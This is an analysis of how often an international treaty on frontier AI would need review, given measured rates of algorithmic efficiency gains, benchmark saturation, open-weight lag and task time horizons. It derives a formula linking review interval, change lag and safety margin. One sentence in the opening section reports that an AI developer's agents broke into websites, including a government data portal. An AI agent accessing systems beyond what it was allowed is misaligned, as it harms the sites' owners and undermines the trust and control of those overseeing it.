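# Matching treaty review cycles to the pace of AI capability change

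## How treaties are kept current

States that make a treaty on weapons or a dangerous technology usually also agree on how to keep it up to date. They schedule meetings at fixed intervals, allow some members to call a meeting early, or set a date when the treaty expires unless they renew it. Diplomats designed most of these arrangements for technologies that took decades to change. AI capabilities now change within months, and governments that wanted an international agreement on advanced AI would have to decide how often to reopen it.

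The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which aims to stop the spread of nuclear weapons and has 191 parties, shows how much AI can change between treaty reviews. Its tenth review conference ended in August 2022, three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and its eleventh ended in May 2026. In August 2022, AI systems could continue a passage of text and complete short pieces of code. By May 2026, they could repair faults in large, unfamiliar software projects, solve International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal standard, and act as agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks online with little supervision. The next conference is due in 2031, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). Six months after the eleventh conference ended, The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*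 reported that OpenAI had acknowledged that its own agents had broken into several websites, including an Australian government data portal.

The comparison with the NPT shows only how much AI changes within one review interval, the time between two scheduled reviews. The NPT does not regulate AI, and ChatGPT made none of its articles obsolete. The interval was also shorter than usual because the pandemic delayed the tenth conference, planned for spring 2020, by more than two years.

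### The three instruments

A review conference is a scheduled meeting at which a treaty's member states assess how it works and agree on follow-up. No state has to request one if the treaty text or an earlier conference has fixed the date. Much of the work is reviewing past years. According to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament research group, the parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) divided its provisions among three main committees for the 1995 conference and concentrated on the five years since the previous review. Since then they have also set an agenda for the years ahead. According to NTI, a Washington organisation that works on nuclear security, they prepare for each conference with ten-day meetings in each of the three years before it.

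If delegations agree, they adopt a final document that contains an assessment, promises of further work and sometimes a shared reading of a disputed clause. Whether or not they agree, the treaty stays in force and its text doesn't change. When the NPT conference closed without an agreed document in May 2026, Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's high representative for disarmament affairs, said that the parties' legal obligations remain.

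An extraordinary session is a meeting of the parties outside the regular schedule, held on request or after a trigger, which is a defined event or measurement that obliges or entitles someone to call the meeting. Who may call it depends on the treaty. Under Article XII of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), the 1972 treaty that bans biological weapons, a majority of the parties could bring the first review forward by writing to the depositary governments, the states that keep the treaty's official papers. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) reproduces the clause in *Science and Technology under the Biological Weapons Convention*. An early meeting normally has no greater powers than a scheduled one. If too few states ask, no meeting takes place, and if the meeting fails, the existing rules stay in force. An extraordinary session can therefore bring discussion forward, but it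 does not shorten any later step towards a binding change.

A sunset clause, by contrast, ends an agreement, or part of one, on a set date unless the parties renew it. They can renew the old terms, negotiate new ones or let the agreement lapse. The trade truce between the United States and China is not a treaty, but it works this way. The two governments have extended it to 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, and it will expire then if they do nothing more.

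The NPT once had a provision similar to a sunset clause, but milder. Article X required the parties to meet 25 years after the treaty took effect and decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. Immediate termination was not an option. In May 1995 they extended it indefinitely without a vote, as the United Nations' *The 2005 Review Conference of the Parties* records, and decided to keep holding reviews every five years. Since then, the parties have had no deadline for deciding the treaty's future.

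The default outcome, which applies if the parties reach no agreement, shapes the bargaining from the start. If the treaty stays in force by default, a government that likes the existing rules can wait, whereas if the treaty lapses, waiting favours a government that would rather have no rules.

### Reviewing, interpreting, amending and replacing

Parties review a treaty to determine whether it is working. They may conclude that its wording needs to be clarified, that its wording needs to be changed, or that the whole treaty is outdated, and each conclusion calls for a different action.

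Interpretation is the lightest way to keep a treaty current. The parties agree on what the existing words cover, and under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), the treaty on how treaties work, anyone interpreting the text later must take that agreement into account. This works well for the BWC because its ban covers biological agents "whatever their origin or method of production". As genetic engineering advanced, the parties declared at their second review conference in 1986 that the ban applied to all such developments, without adding new text to the treaty. But interpretation can't go beyond what the words allow, so it can't change the figure in a compute threshold, a limit or duty set by the number of computing operations used to train an AI model.

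Changing a treaty's text requires an amendment, which can be hard to pass. An amendment to the NPT needs the approval of a majority of all parties, including every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty and every party then on the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites. The same majority must then ratify the amendment, and it binds only the parties that have ratified it. The treaty's five nuclear-weapon states, China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, can therefore each block an amendment alone. The BWC is easier to amend. Any party may propose an amendment, which takes effect for the parties that accept it once a majority has done so.

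Some treaties let states add rules without changing existing ones. The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a general framework with five protocols, each covering one category of weapon, such as blinding lasers. In October 2026 seven states proposed talks on a further protocol for autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. Løvold (2026) reports in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* that they proposed 25 days of negotiation over three sessions in 2027, with a draft ready for that year's annual meeting. The most far-reaching option is to negotiate a new treaty and retire the old one. New START, a nuclear arms agreement the United States and Russia signed in 2010, replaced their 2002 treaty.

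A new treaty, a protocol and most amendments pass through the same stages. At adoption, the negotiating states settle the text. A state that signs declares its support and must then refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. It formally consents to be bound by ratifying the treaty, often after a vote in parliament. The treaty becomes legally binding when it enters into force, usually after enough states have ratified it. Along the way, negotiators make decisions either by majority vote or by consensus, which requires that nobody present objects and so allows one government to block a decision.

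The only binding international treaty written specifically about AI shows how long the stages can take. The Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 states concerned with human rights, adopted its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence on 17 May 2024 and opened it for signature that September. The treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe member states, and then enters into force after at least three more months, according to the legal publisher LexBlog. In late October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatures and one ratification. The European Union had ratified on 15 May 2026, almost two years after adoption, but it is not a member state of the Council of Europe, so the treaty still had none of the three member-state ratifications it needed.

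Part of the delay is ordinary parliamentary and legal work. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian account of an analysis by the lawyer Mujib Jimoh, adds a political reason. Once the convention is in force, a conference of its parties will interpret it and monitor how governments apply it, and over time these interpretations could limit governments' freedom to regulate AI at home. If Jimoh is right, the prospect of regular review can itself delay a treaty's entry into force.

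### Where the five-year review comes from

The NPT opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and entered into force on 5 March 1970. The United Nations' *Final Document of the Review Conference of the Parties* quotes Article VIII, which provided for a conference in Geneva five years after entry into force "to review the operation of this Treaty". After that, the article allowed a majority of the parties to request further conferences at five-year intervals. The parties kept requesting them, and *History of the NPT 1975-1995*, by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that monitors the treaty, lists conferences in 1975, 1980, 1985, 1990 and 1995. A decision in 1995 made the five-year cycle a standing arrangement.

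The BWC repeats the formula almost word for word. Its Article XII provides for only one review, five years after entry into force or earlier if a majority requests it. The parties themselves decided to hold more. The five-year cycle is therefore largely a custom that states built on two clauses about a first meeting, neither of which gives a reason for choosing five years.

The five-year interval between review conferences was tolerable for nuclear weapons because what the NPT controls seldom changed fundamentally from one conference to the next. The treaty controls enriched uranium and plutonium, which a state can make only in large plants that take years to build and that inspectors can visit. The physics of a bomb was the same in 1975 as in 1970. A conference could still come too late to address a crisis over a particular country.

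Periodic review was already a poorer fit for biology. Researchers first spliced genes from different organisms in 1972 and 1973, after the BWC had opened for signature but before it entered into force in 1975. Article XII does require the review to "take into account any new scientific and technological developments relevant to the Convention". The NPT has no such requirement. The BWC's ban was also broad enough that it could cover new developments, but if one fell outside it, the parties had no quick way to change the text.

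### International agreement on AI in late 2026

No binding treaty limits frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The Council of Europe convention would not do so even if it were in force. Private companies build most of the leading models, and Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, judged that the convention's exemption of most private-sector activity will probably limit its effect. The EU has declared that it will apply the convention's principles to companies through its existing AI Act.

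The United States openly opposes global AI rules. At the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026, the White House adviser Michael Kratsios urged governments to build their own expertise and to limit cooperation to sharing good practice. Britain, France and China asked for more (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026). President Trump went further at a summit of Pacific leaders in Shenzhen in November, rejecting "any form of globalist regulation" (Hürriyet Daily News, *US opposes globalist regulation of AI*, 2026).

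In September, Washington and Beijing agreed on a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI. After Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that the leaders had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This was an oral understanding, as described by one side. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported promises of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough. Before the meeting, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, had called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

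The seven states' proposal on autonomous weapons came before the CCW's own review conference in Geneva the same week. The CCW has 128 parties and decides by consensus. On 21 November delegates settled for two more years of talks to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, with no commitment to binding rules, according to an Associated Press report in the Jamaica Gleaner, *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Around 100 countries had backed regulation, according to Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026), and Nakamitsu regretted that the states had not reviewed how the existing convention was working. The conference took place on schedule with the technology on its agenda, but it did not review the old rules or agree to negotiate binding new ones.

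Two days later, at an AI safety summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to draw up a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He leaves office at the end of December, so the deadline will fall to his successor. Participants also urged support for an initiative to keep frontier models under human control. The summit did not aim to produce a treaty or binding rules, according to the Romanian agency Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*. Goldberg's *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN* found that governments were sharply divided in how they perceived AI's risks, particularly between rich and poor countries.

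If governments conclude a treaty on frontier AI, its review timetable will have to rest on estimates of how quickly its rules would become outdated and how long the parties would need to bring better ones into force. The change lag is the time from the start of a review until its result binds the parties. If the rules become outdated faster than the parties can replace them, meeting more often will not be enough on its own. Earlier reviews, sessions called after an event and automatic expiry all put pressure on governments to act sooner, but they all have drawbacks. Delegations tire, a government whose consent the others need can demand concessions, and an agreement lapses if nobody renews it in time. Because no such treaty exists, the evidence has to come from other regimes, drafts of AI treaties and the AI rules that some governments already enforce at home.

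## What goes out of date in an AI treaty, and how fast

Some parts of an AI treaty, such as a duty to report serious accidents, would go out of date slowly because they make as much sense for newer models as for current ones. Other provisions depend on facts about the technology at the time of signing: how much computation it takes to train a dangerous model, how well the best models do on a test, which companies can build them, and what experts believe the models can do. Researchers have measured how fast each of these facts changes, though some of the measurements are much more precise than others.

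### Compute thresholds

A compute threshold works only while training computation is a fair guide to what a model can do. Gains in algorithmic efficiency make it a worse guide, because developers then need less computation to reach a given level of performance. Suppose a treaty restricts every model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, because models of that size have shown a dangerous capability. If efficiency improves threefold a year, a developer can produce the same capability with about 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations after one year and 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two, and the treaty would not restrict either model.

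The threefold figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues. They started from a scaling law, a formula that predicts a language model's error from its size and its training data:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next piece of text. N is the number of parameters, the model's adjustable values, and D is the amount of training text. E is the error that remains however large N and D become, and A, B, α and β are constants. The authors replaced N and D with "effective" quantities that grow exponentially with the calendar year, so that a model trained later performs as if it were larger and had seen more text. If effective size grows at a rate g and effective data at a rate h, then after t years a developer can reach the same loss with N smaller by a factor of e^(gt) and D smaller by a factor of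 e^(ht). Training computation is roughly proportional to N times D, so the computation needed shrinks by a factor of e^((g+h)t). A threefold yearly improvement means g and h add up to about 1.1.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares this result, a halving of the required computation about every eight months, with two similar estimates. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, estimated the improvement at about fourfold a year. Gundlach and colleagues estimated threefold from the prices of openly available models, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. The agreement supports the result less than it appears to, because Amodei called his number a guess and Gundlach's team inferred theirs from prices.

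MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a much higher estimate. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI. The author picked out the models from 2023 to 2025 that used training computation most efficiently at each date and drew a best-fit line through them. On that analysis, the training computation needed to match a given level of capability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year.

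The estimates differ partly because they cover different things. Ho's data run from 2012 to 2023 and mostly concern pre-training, in which a model learns from a large body of text. The MIRI analysis covers later years and includes post-training, in which developers refine the model, for example by training it to reason through problems. It also measures catch-up, the training computation needed to match a result someone else has already achieved. Some of the apparent gain may be spurious, because later developers may tune their models to the benchmarks and test questions may leak into training data. Reasoning models also use more computation when they answer, which a count of training computation leaves out.

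Catch-up, the fall in the computation needed to reproduce an existing capability, matters most for a treaty. A threshold is meant to keep a known dangerous capability under control, and it fails when a later developer can reproduce that capability with a training run below the threshold. If efficiency improves threefold a year, the computation required halves every seven to eight months. At sixteenfold it halves every three months, and at sixtyfold every two.

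Nobody can yet say with confidence which rate is right. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, concludes that the computation required to reach a given level of capability falls severalfold each year, and possibly tenfold or more. Epoch has also given a central estimate of about sixfold, with a range from one (no improvement) to fifty. The data are sparse, and relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten. Much of the gain may come from better training data, and if so it will not reach every developer equally, because companies can keep data to themselves more easily than ideas.

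A fixed threshold can become too broad as well. Globaia, a group that charts AI data, estimates that the computation used in frontier training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. More models therefore cross any fixed threshold each year, including some that are no longer unusual. This would waste inspectors' time but would not let a dangerous model through.

### Capability tests

A capability threshold avoids the problem of efficiency because it applies to what a model can do, however its developer trained it. But every test has a maximum score, and once the best models approach it, the parties can no longer tell a model slightly above the threshold from one far above it. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) observe in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that most AI benchmarks reach this point within years or even months of their introduction.

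FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems run by Epoch, lasted about fourteen months. At launch in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the original 50 problems, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). In June 2026 Epoch issued a corrected set of 43, after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set in September. Vellum, a software company that reproduces OpenAI's figures, gives 87.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 73.2% for its Claude Opus 5. Epoch then declared the tier saturated, only about three months after issuing the corrected set. The 5% and 97.6% scores are not directly comparable because the problems changed in between.

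A model's score can depend heavily on how the test is run, as results on ARC-AGI-3 show. The test places a model in unfamiliar environments, all of which people can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, no frontier model reached 1%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July. In September, the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test, and 99.9% with a harness that used memory-management features designed by OpenAI. The higher score would mean the test lasted about six months, while the standard score leaves room to measure further progress. If a treaty had set its threshold at 80%, Astra would have crossed it only with the second harness, so the text would have to specify the harness as well as the score.

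A saturated test still has some value because the duties attached to its threshold still apply to any model that exceeds it. But the parties can no longer use the test to impose stricter duties on more dangerous models, and they will need a harder test for that.

### Coverage of developers

A treaty that places duties on a few leading companies works only while no one else has dangerous models. That changes when other developers catch up, especially developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and modify. Once such a model is public, no government can recall the copies.

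Researchers measure how far open-weight models trail closed ones by finding when a closed model first performed as well as the best open-weight model. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026. Over the same period, the gap averaged 8 points on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. At the frontier's recent pace of about 14 points a year, gaining 8 points would take nearly seven months, longer than the measured four-month lag.

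The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found a similar delay on hacking and other cyber tasks. According to its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

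Other evidence suggests a longer delay. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October 2026 the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, trailed by six to seven months on Epoch's own cyber index. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models. *How far behind are open models?* compared public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers have not seen, and concluded that the gap is almost twice as large as the public tests show. If so, a four-month lag could be seven or eight months. The trend is also unclear. AISI's figures show the gap narrowing, while Epoch's overall estimate rose from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026.

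A lag of several months is still short, and an older capability can remain dangerous. In an Epoch AI test published in October 2026, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser, at roughly $1,000 each, using security fixes that the browser's makers had published but not yet sent to users. In 2025, Epoch found that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the frontier within a year. Rules on large data centres would not cover such models.

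How much of this a treaty would miss depends on which countries join. Z.ai, which makes GLM, and DeepSeek are Chinese companies, so a treaty that included China could place duties on them before they released a model. Without China, the treaty would begin to lose coverage of each new capability within months. The open-weight lag measures only one way a capability can spread. Theft of a closed model, or a secret programme in a country outside the treaty, could spread it sooner.

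### The shared picture of risk

Negotiators would also rely on a shared view of what AI can do when deciding which capabilities to list in a treaty and what inspectors should look for. If models later do things the negotiators thought remote, the parties may comply with every article and still be guarding against the wrong dangers.

The 50% time horizon, devised by the independent AI evaluator METR, is one way to follow this change. It is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR assembles self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a computer can score. It pays professionals to attempt them and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, or uses estimates where it has no reliable timings.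 It then has an AI agent attempt each task six times.

Next, METR fits a curve to the results. Success falls as tasks get longer, and Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the fit as a logistic regression on the logarithm of the human time. It can be written as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where p is the chance of success, t is the time a person takes, k sets how sharply success drops with length, and h is the horizon. When t equals h, the fraction is one half. METR repeats the calculation for successive models and plots the results against their release dates to find how long the horizon takes to double.

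A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours. Agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and results on individual tasks vary widely. On tasks of about two hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are for someone new to a project, who takes longer than a colleague familiar with it.

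*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) found that the time horizon of AI models, meaning the length of task in human working time that they complete half the time, had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its task set from 170 to 228 and recalculated the rate. The doubling time since 2019 was similar, at 196 days, but it was 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. By the new estimates, the horizon rose from about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023 to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025.

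Much of the difference between the 89-day estimate and later estimates of about four months comes from their starting dates, so the later figures do not necessarily mean that progress has slowed. Globaia, using data up to April 2026, gives 129 days for the period since 2023, almost the same as METR's 131. Over a year, a doubling time of 196 days multiplies the horizon by about 3.6, one of 130 days by 7, and one of 89 days by 17. To choose among these rates, a negotiator would first have to decide whether a lasting change began in 2024.

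The measurements are quite uncertain. The January revision cut the doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89. METR attributes the changed estimates mainly to the new tasks and random noise, and in small part to a change in testing software. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes, or about two doublings, so the position of the frontier is uncertain by six months or more. In March 2026 METR corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered the horizons of some recent models by up to a fifth.

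The test has also begun to run out of difficult tasks. Only 31 of its 228 tasks take a person eight hours or longer, and METR had timed people on just five of those. In May 2026, just over three months after introducing the larger set, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its results and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It is therefore unknown whether the horizon has kept doubling since then. The tasks are also tidier than most real work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and computer use and found similar exponential growth, though from very different levels.

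The Epoch Capabilities Index covers a wider range of abilities and can still measure progress after models reach the top score on any single test. Ho and colleagues designed its method, which estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, so that models that took different tests can be placed on one scale. The units are arbitrary, set by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A fourteen-point gain therefore does not correspond to a fixed increase in danger, and the index has no doubling time.

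The best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, according to Epoch AI. An earlier Epoch calculation, reported by Aigazine, found a rise of 15.3 points a year since April 2024, compared with 8.1 before. The rise has been steady within the newer period, with a gain of 12.5 points in the ten months from GPT-5 in August 2025 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, or 15 a year. This supports the view that progress sped up in 2024, but the index showed no sign of a further acceleration up to mid-2026. The time horizon could still be growing exponentially, because each additional point on the index may correspond to multiplying task length by the same factor.

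Treaty parties might care more about particular dangers than about general ability. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete unaided was doubling roughly every eight months. In 2025 the institute tested the first model able to finish tasks that usually require more than ten years of human experience. Its later *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) found that newer models were ahead of the earlier trend. A list of cyber risks based on the older figures would have underestimated those risks within months.

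### Whether the rates will hold

New evidence in November 2026 raised the possibility that the rates are increasing. METR spent eleven weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, with access to internal data and interviews with about 15 employees. Globaia reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index grew by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and have grown by about 29 points a year since. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the ratio of the two rates as 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR ruled out faster growth in training computation as the cause and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

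The finding concerns one company and mostly tasks with clear answers. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning.

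The record on the public index has also risen since then, reaching 174 in November with Claude Fable 5.2, according to Globaia. That is 24 points above GPT-5 in about fifteen months, or 19 points a year. One model is weak evidence for a new trend, and Epoch's periodic recalculations can shift scores by a few points.

Forecasters disagree about how fast AI will advance from here. Six forecasters at the AI Futures Project added METR's result to their model, and all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, meaning a system that can do all of a leading company's coding and match its best people's judgment about research. The publication Scheme argues that a one-time jump fits the data equally well. If the real speed-up is only 1.2 to 1.5 times, it expects superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, around 2030. Globaia's summary of the forecasts says 2027 would bring about two years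 of progress at the older rate if today's pace holds, and four to five years if each improvement speeds up the next. A review timetable fixed in 2026 would have to work under either forecast.

| Provision | Measure | Rate | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | Training computation needed for a fixed level of performance | Falls about 3-fold a year (2012–2023), or 16- to 60-fold for catch-up (2023–2025) | Sparse data; one central estimate of 6-fold has a range of 1 to 50 |
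| Capability threshold | Time from a test's launch to a near-maximum score | About 14 months for FrontierMath Tier 4; about 6 months for ARC-AGI-3 with the developer-designed features | Tier 4's problems changed; ARC-AGI-3 is not saturated on the standard harness |
| Coverage of developers | Lag of open-weight models behind closed ones | About 4 months overall; 4–7 months on cyber tasks | Public tests may understate the lag by almost half |
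| Risk picture: software tasks | 50% time horizon | Doubles in 196 days (since 2019), 131 days (since 2023) or 89 days (since 2024) | Unreliable above 16 hours; sensitive to the choice of tasks |
| Risk picture: general ability | Epoch Capabilities Index | Rises 14–15 points a year since 2024 | Arbitrary units; possible acceleration in late 2026 |
| Risk picture: cyber tasks | Length of tasks completed unaided | Doubles about every 8 months | Newer models have run ahead of this trend |

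## Calculating a review interval from a growth rate

Proposals for keeping AI rules current differ widely in how often they call for reviews. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil have drafted a treaty whose parties would meet at least once a year to review a compute threshold, according to Scholefield, Martin and Barten's *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025). In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) recommend that regulators examine such thresholds "at least every couple of months", and more often if efficiency improves faster. Their advice was for the US Secretary of Commerce, who could change a threshold without the consent of other governments. Treaty parties would have to agree on any change, so their review interval must allow for delay.

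The growth rates that researchers have measured are enough to calculate a review interval. The formula below is original reasoning, not a published result, and it is only as reliable as its assumptions. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, makes a similar calculation for withdrawal from a treaty, recommending four months' notice because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and the remaining parties would need that long to respond to a rival outside the agreement.

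### Deriving the formula

The calculation uses four quantities. T is the review interval and L is the change lag, both counted in months from the start of a review. d is the doubling time of the quantity the rule depends on. For a compute threshold, d is the time it takes for the computation needed for a given capability to halve. M is the safety margin, the factor by which that quantity can change before the rule stops serving its purpose. If the smallest training run that can produce a dangerous capability takes 10²⁶ operations and the parties set their threshold at 10²⁵, M is 10.

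In t months, a steadily changing quantity changes by a factor of 2^(t/d). The margin runs out when that factor reaches M:

2^(t/d) = M, so t = d × log₂(M)

The logarithm counts the doublings that fit within the margin. A tenfold margin holds 3.32 of them.

The parties choose each rule using the evidence they have when a review starts. The rule takes effect L months later and stays in force until the result of the next review replaces it. By then the evidence behind it is T + L months old, and the margin has to last that long:

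T + L ≤ d × log₂(M), so T ≤ d × log₂(M) − L

In the worst case, a new training method appears the day after a review. The parties then can't consider it until the next review, almost T months later, and their response takes another L months to bind. The delay would be only about L months if the method appeared just before a review. The parties can't control when discoveries happen, so the interval has to allow for the longer delay.

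The formula also assumes that every review succeeds and restores the full margin. If the parties disagree, as they did at the NPT conference in May 2026, the old rule has to last another interval. Allowing for one failed review between successful ones changes the condition to 2T + L ≤ d × log₂(M), which halves the permitted interval.

### A compute threshold with a tenfold margin

If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, the required computation halves every 12/log₂(g) months. The table applies the formula to four of the rates researchers have estimated, with a tenfold margin and three assumed lags.

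| Efficiency gain per year | Halving time | Margin lasts | Longest interval, 6-month lag | Longest interval, 12-month lag | Longest interval, 24-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 7.6 months | 25 months | 19 months | 13 months | 1 month |
| 6-fold | 4.6 months | 15 months | 9 months | 3 months | None |
| 16-fold | 3.0 months | 10 months | 4 months | None | None |
| 60-fold | 2.0 months | 7 months | Under 1 month | None | None |

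An example in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) agrees with the first row. At threefold growth, a model that needed 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips to train in 2022 would need about 1,000 two years later.

Miotti and Wasil's yearly meeting would therefore be frequent enough at threefold growth if the parties could bring changes into force within 13 months. At sixfold growth they would have about three months. At sixteenfold growth a yearly meeting would be too late even if every decision took effect immediately.

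The calculation can also start from a review cycle and give the change that a rule would have to withstand between reviews. Suppose an AI treaty copied the NPT's five-year cycle. At threefold annual growth, the computation needed for a given level of performance falls by a factor of 3⁵, or 243, between reviews, so performance that needed 10²⁵ operations at the first review needs about 4 × 10²² at the second. Eight H100 chips could perform that many operations in about two months at their full rated speed, although real training runs are slower. Over a three-year cycle, the requirement falls by a factor of 27, to about 4 × 10²³ operations.

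| Efficiency gain per year | What 10²⁵ becomes after 3 years | What 10²⁵ becomes after 5 years | Margin needed, 3-year cycle and 12-month lag | Margin needed, 5-year cycle and 12-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.7 × 10²³ | 4.1 × 10²² | 81 | 729 |
| 6-fold | 4.6 × 10²² | 1.3 × 10²¹ | 1,296 | 46,656 |
| 16-fold | 2.4 × 10²¹ | 9.5 × 10¹⁸ | 65,536 | About 17 million |

The sixteenfold row is a calculation rather than a forecast. One H100 could perform 9.5 × 10¹⁸ operations in under three hours, and it is hard to believe that efficiency could improve that far in five years. But even at the slowest rate in the table, a five-year cycle would require a margin of several hundred.

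The same method works for other parts of a treaty. Suppose negotiators expect their list of dangerous capabilities to serve until AI agents can complete tasks four times as long as today's, a margin of two doublings. At METR's doubling times of 196, 131 and 89 days, the list would last about 13, nine and six months. Subtracting a 12-month lag leaves one month at the slowest rate and no time at the other two. For a capability test, which has no doubling time, the test's useful life can replace d × log₂(M) in the formula. FrontierMath Tier 4 lasted about 14 months, so a review would have to begin within two months of the test's launch to replace it in time.

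### When more frequent reviews cannot help

Even if the parties reviewed a threshold continuously, so that T fell to zero, each new rule would rest on evidence L months old when it took effect. With sixteenfold annual growth and a 12-month lag, the required computation falls by a factor of 16 while governments are approving the change, so a rule with a tenfold margin is already inadequate on the day it enters into force.

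This happens whenever L exceeds d × log₂(M). No positive T satisfies the formula, and meeting more often only produces more rules that arrive too late. Unless growth slows, the parties have to shorten the lag, enlarge the margin or adopt a rule that adjusts itself, such as a threshold that falls each year on a schedule set in the treaty. In the sixteenfold example, they would need to bring changes into force in less than ten months or choose a margin above 16. To keep a yearly review with a 12-month lag, they would need a margin of 256.

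Cutting the lag by a month always adds a month to the permitted interval. Doubling the margin adds one doubling time, which is 7.6 months at threefold annual growth, three months at sixteenfold and two at sixtyfold. The faster AI changes, the less the parties gain from widening the margin compared with speeding up approval.

### What reviews cost

The formula gives the longest interval that keeps a rule adequate. It does not show whether the parties should meet more often, which depends on the burden of holding reviews and the harm from outdated rules.

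Suppose each review costs c, including technical studies and the time of ministers and delegations. Suppose also that a fresh rule does no harm and that the yearly harm then rises steadily, by h for each year of the rule's age. Over an interval of T years, the harm adds up to hT²/2, the area of a triangle with base T and height hT. That is hT/2 per year. Reviews cost c/T per year, so the total yearly cost is

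c/T + hT/2

A longer interval saves money on reviews but adds harm. The total is lowest when its derivative, −c/T² + h/2, equals zero:

T = √(2c/h)

Businesses use the same square-root rule to decide how much stock to order at once, and engineers use it to decide how often a long computation should save its progress.

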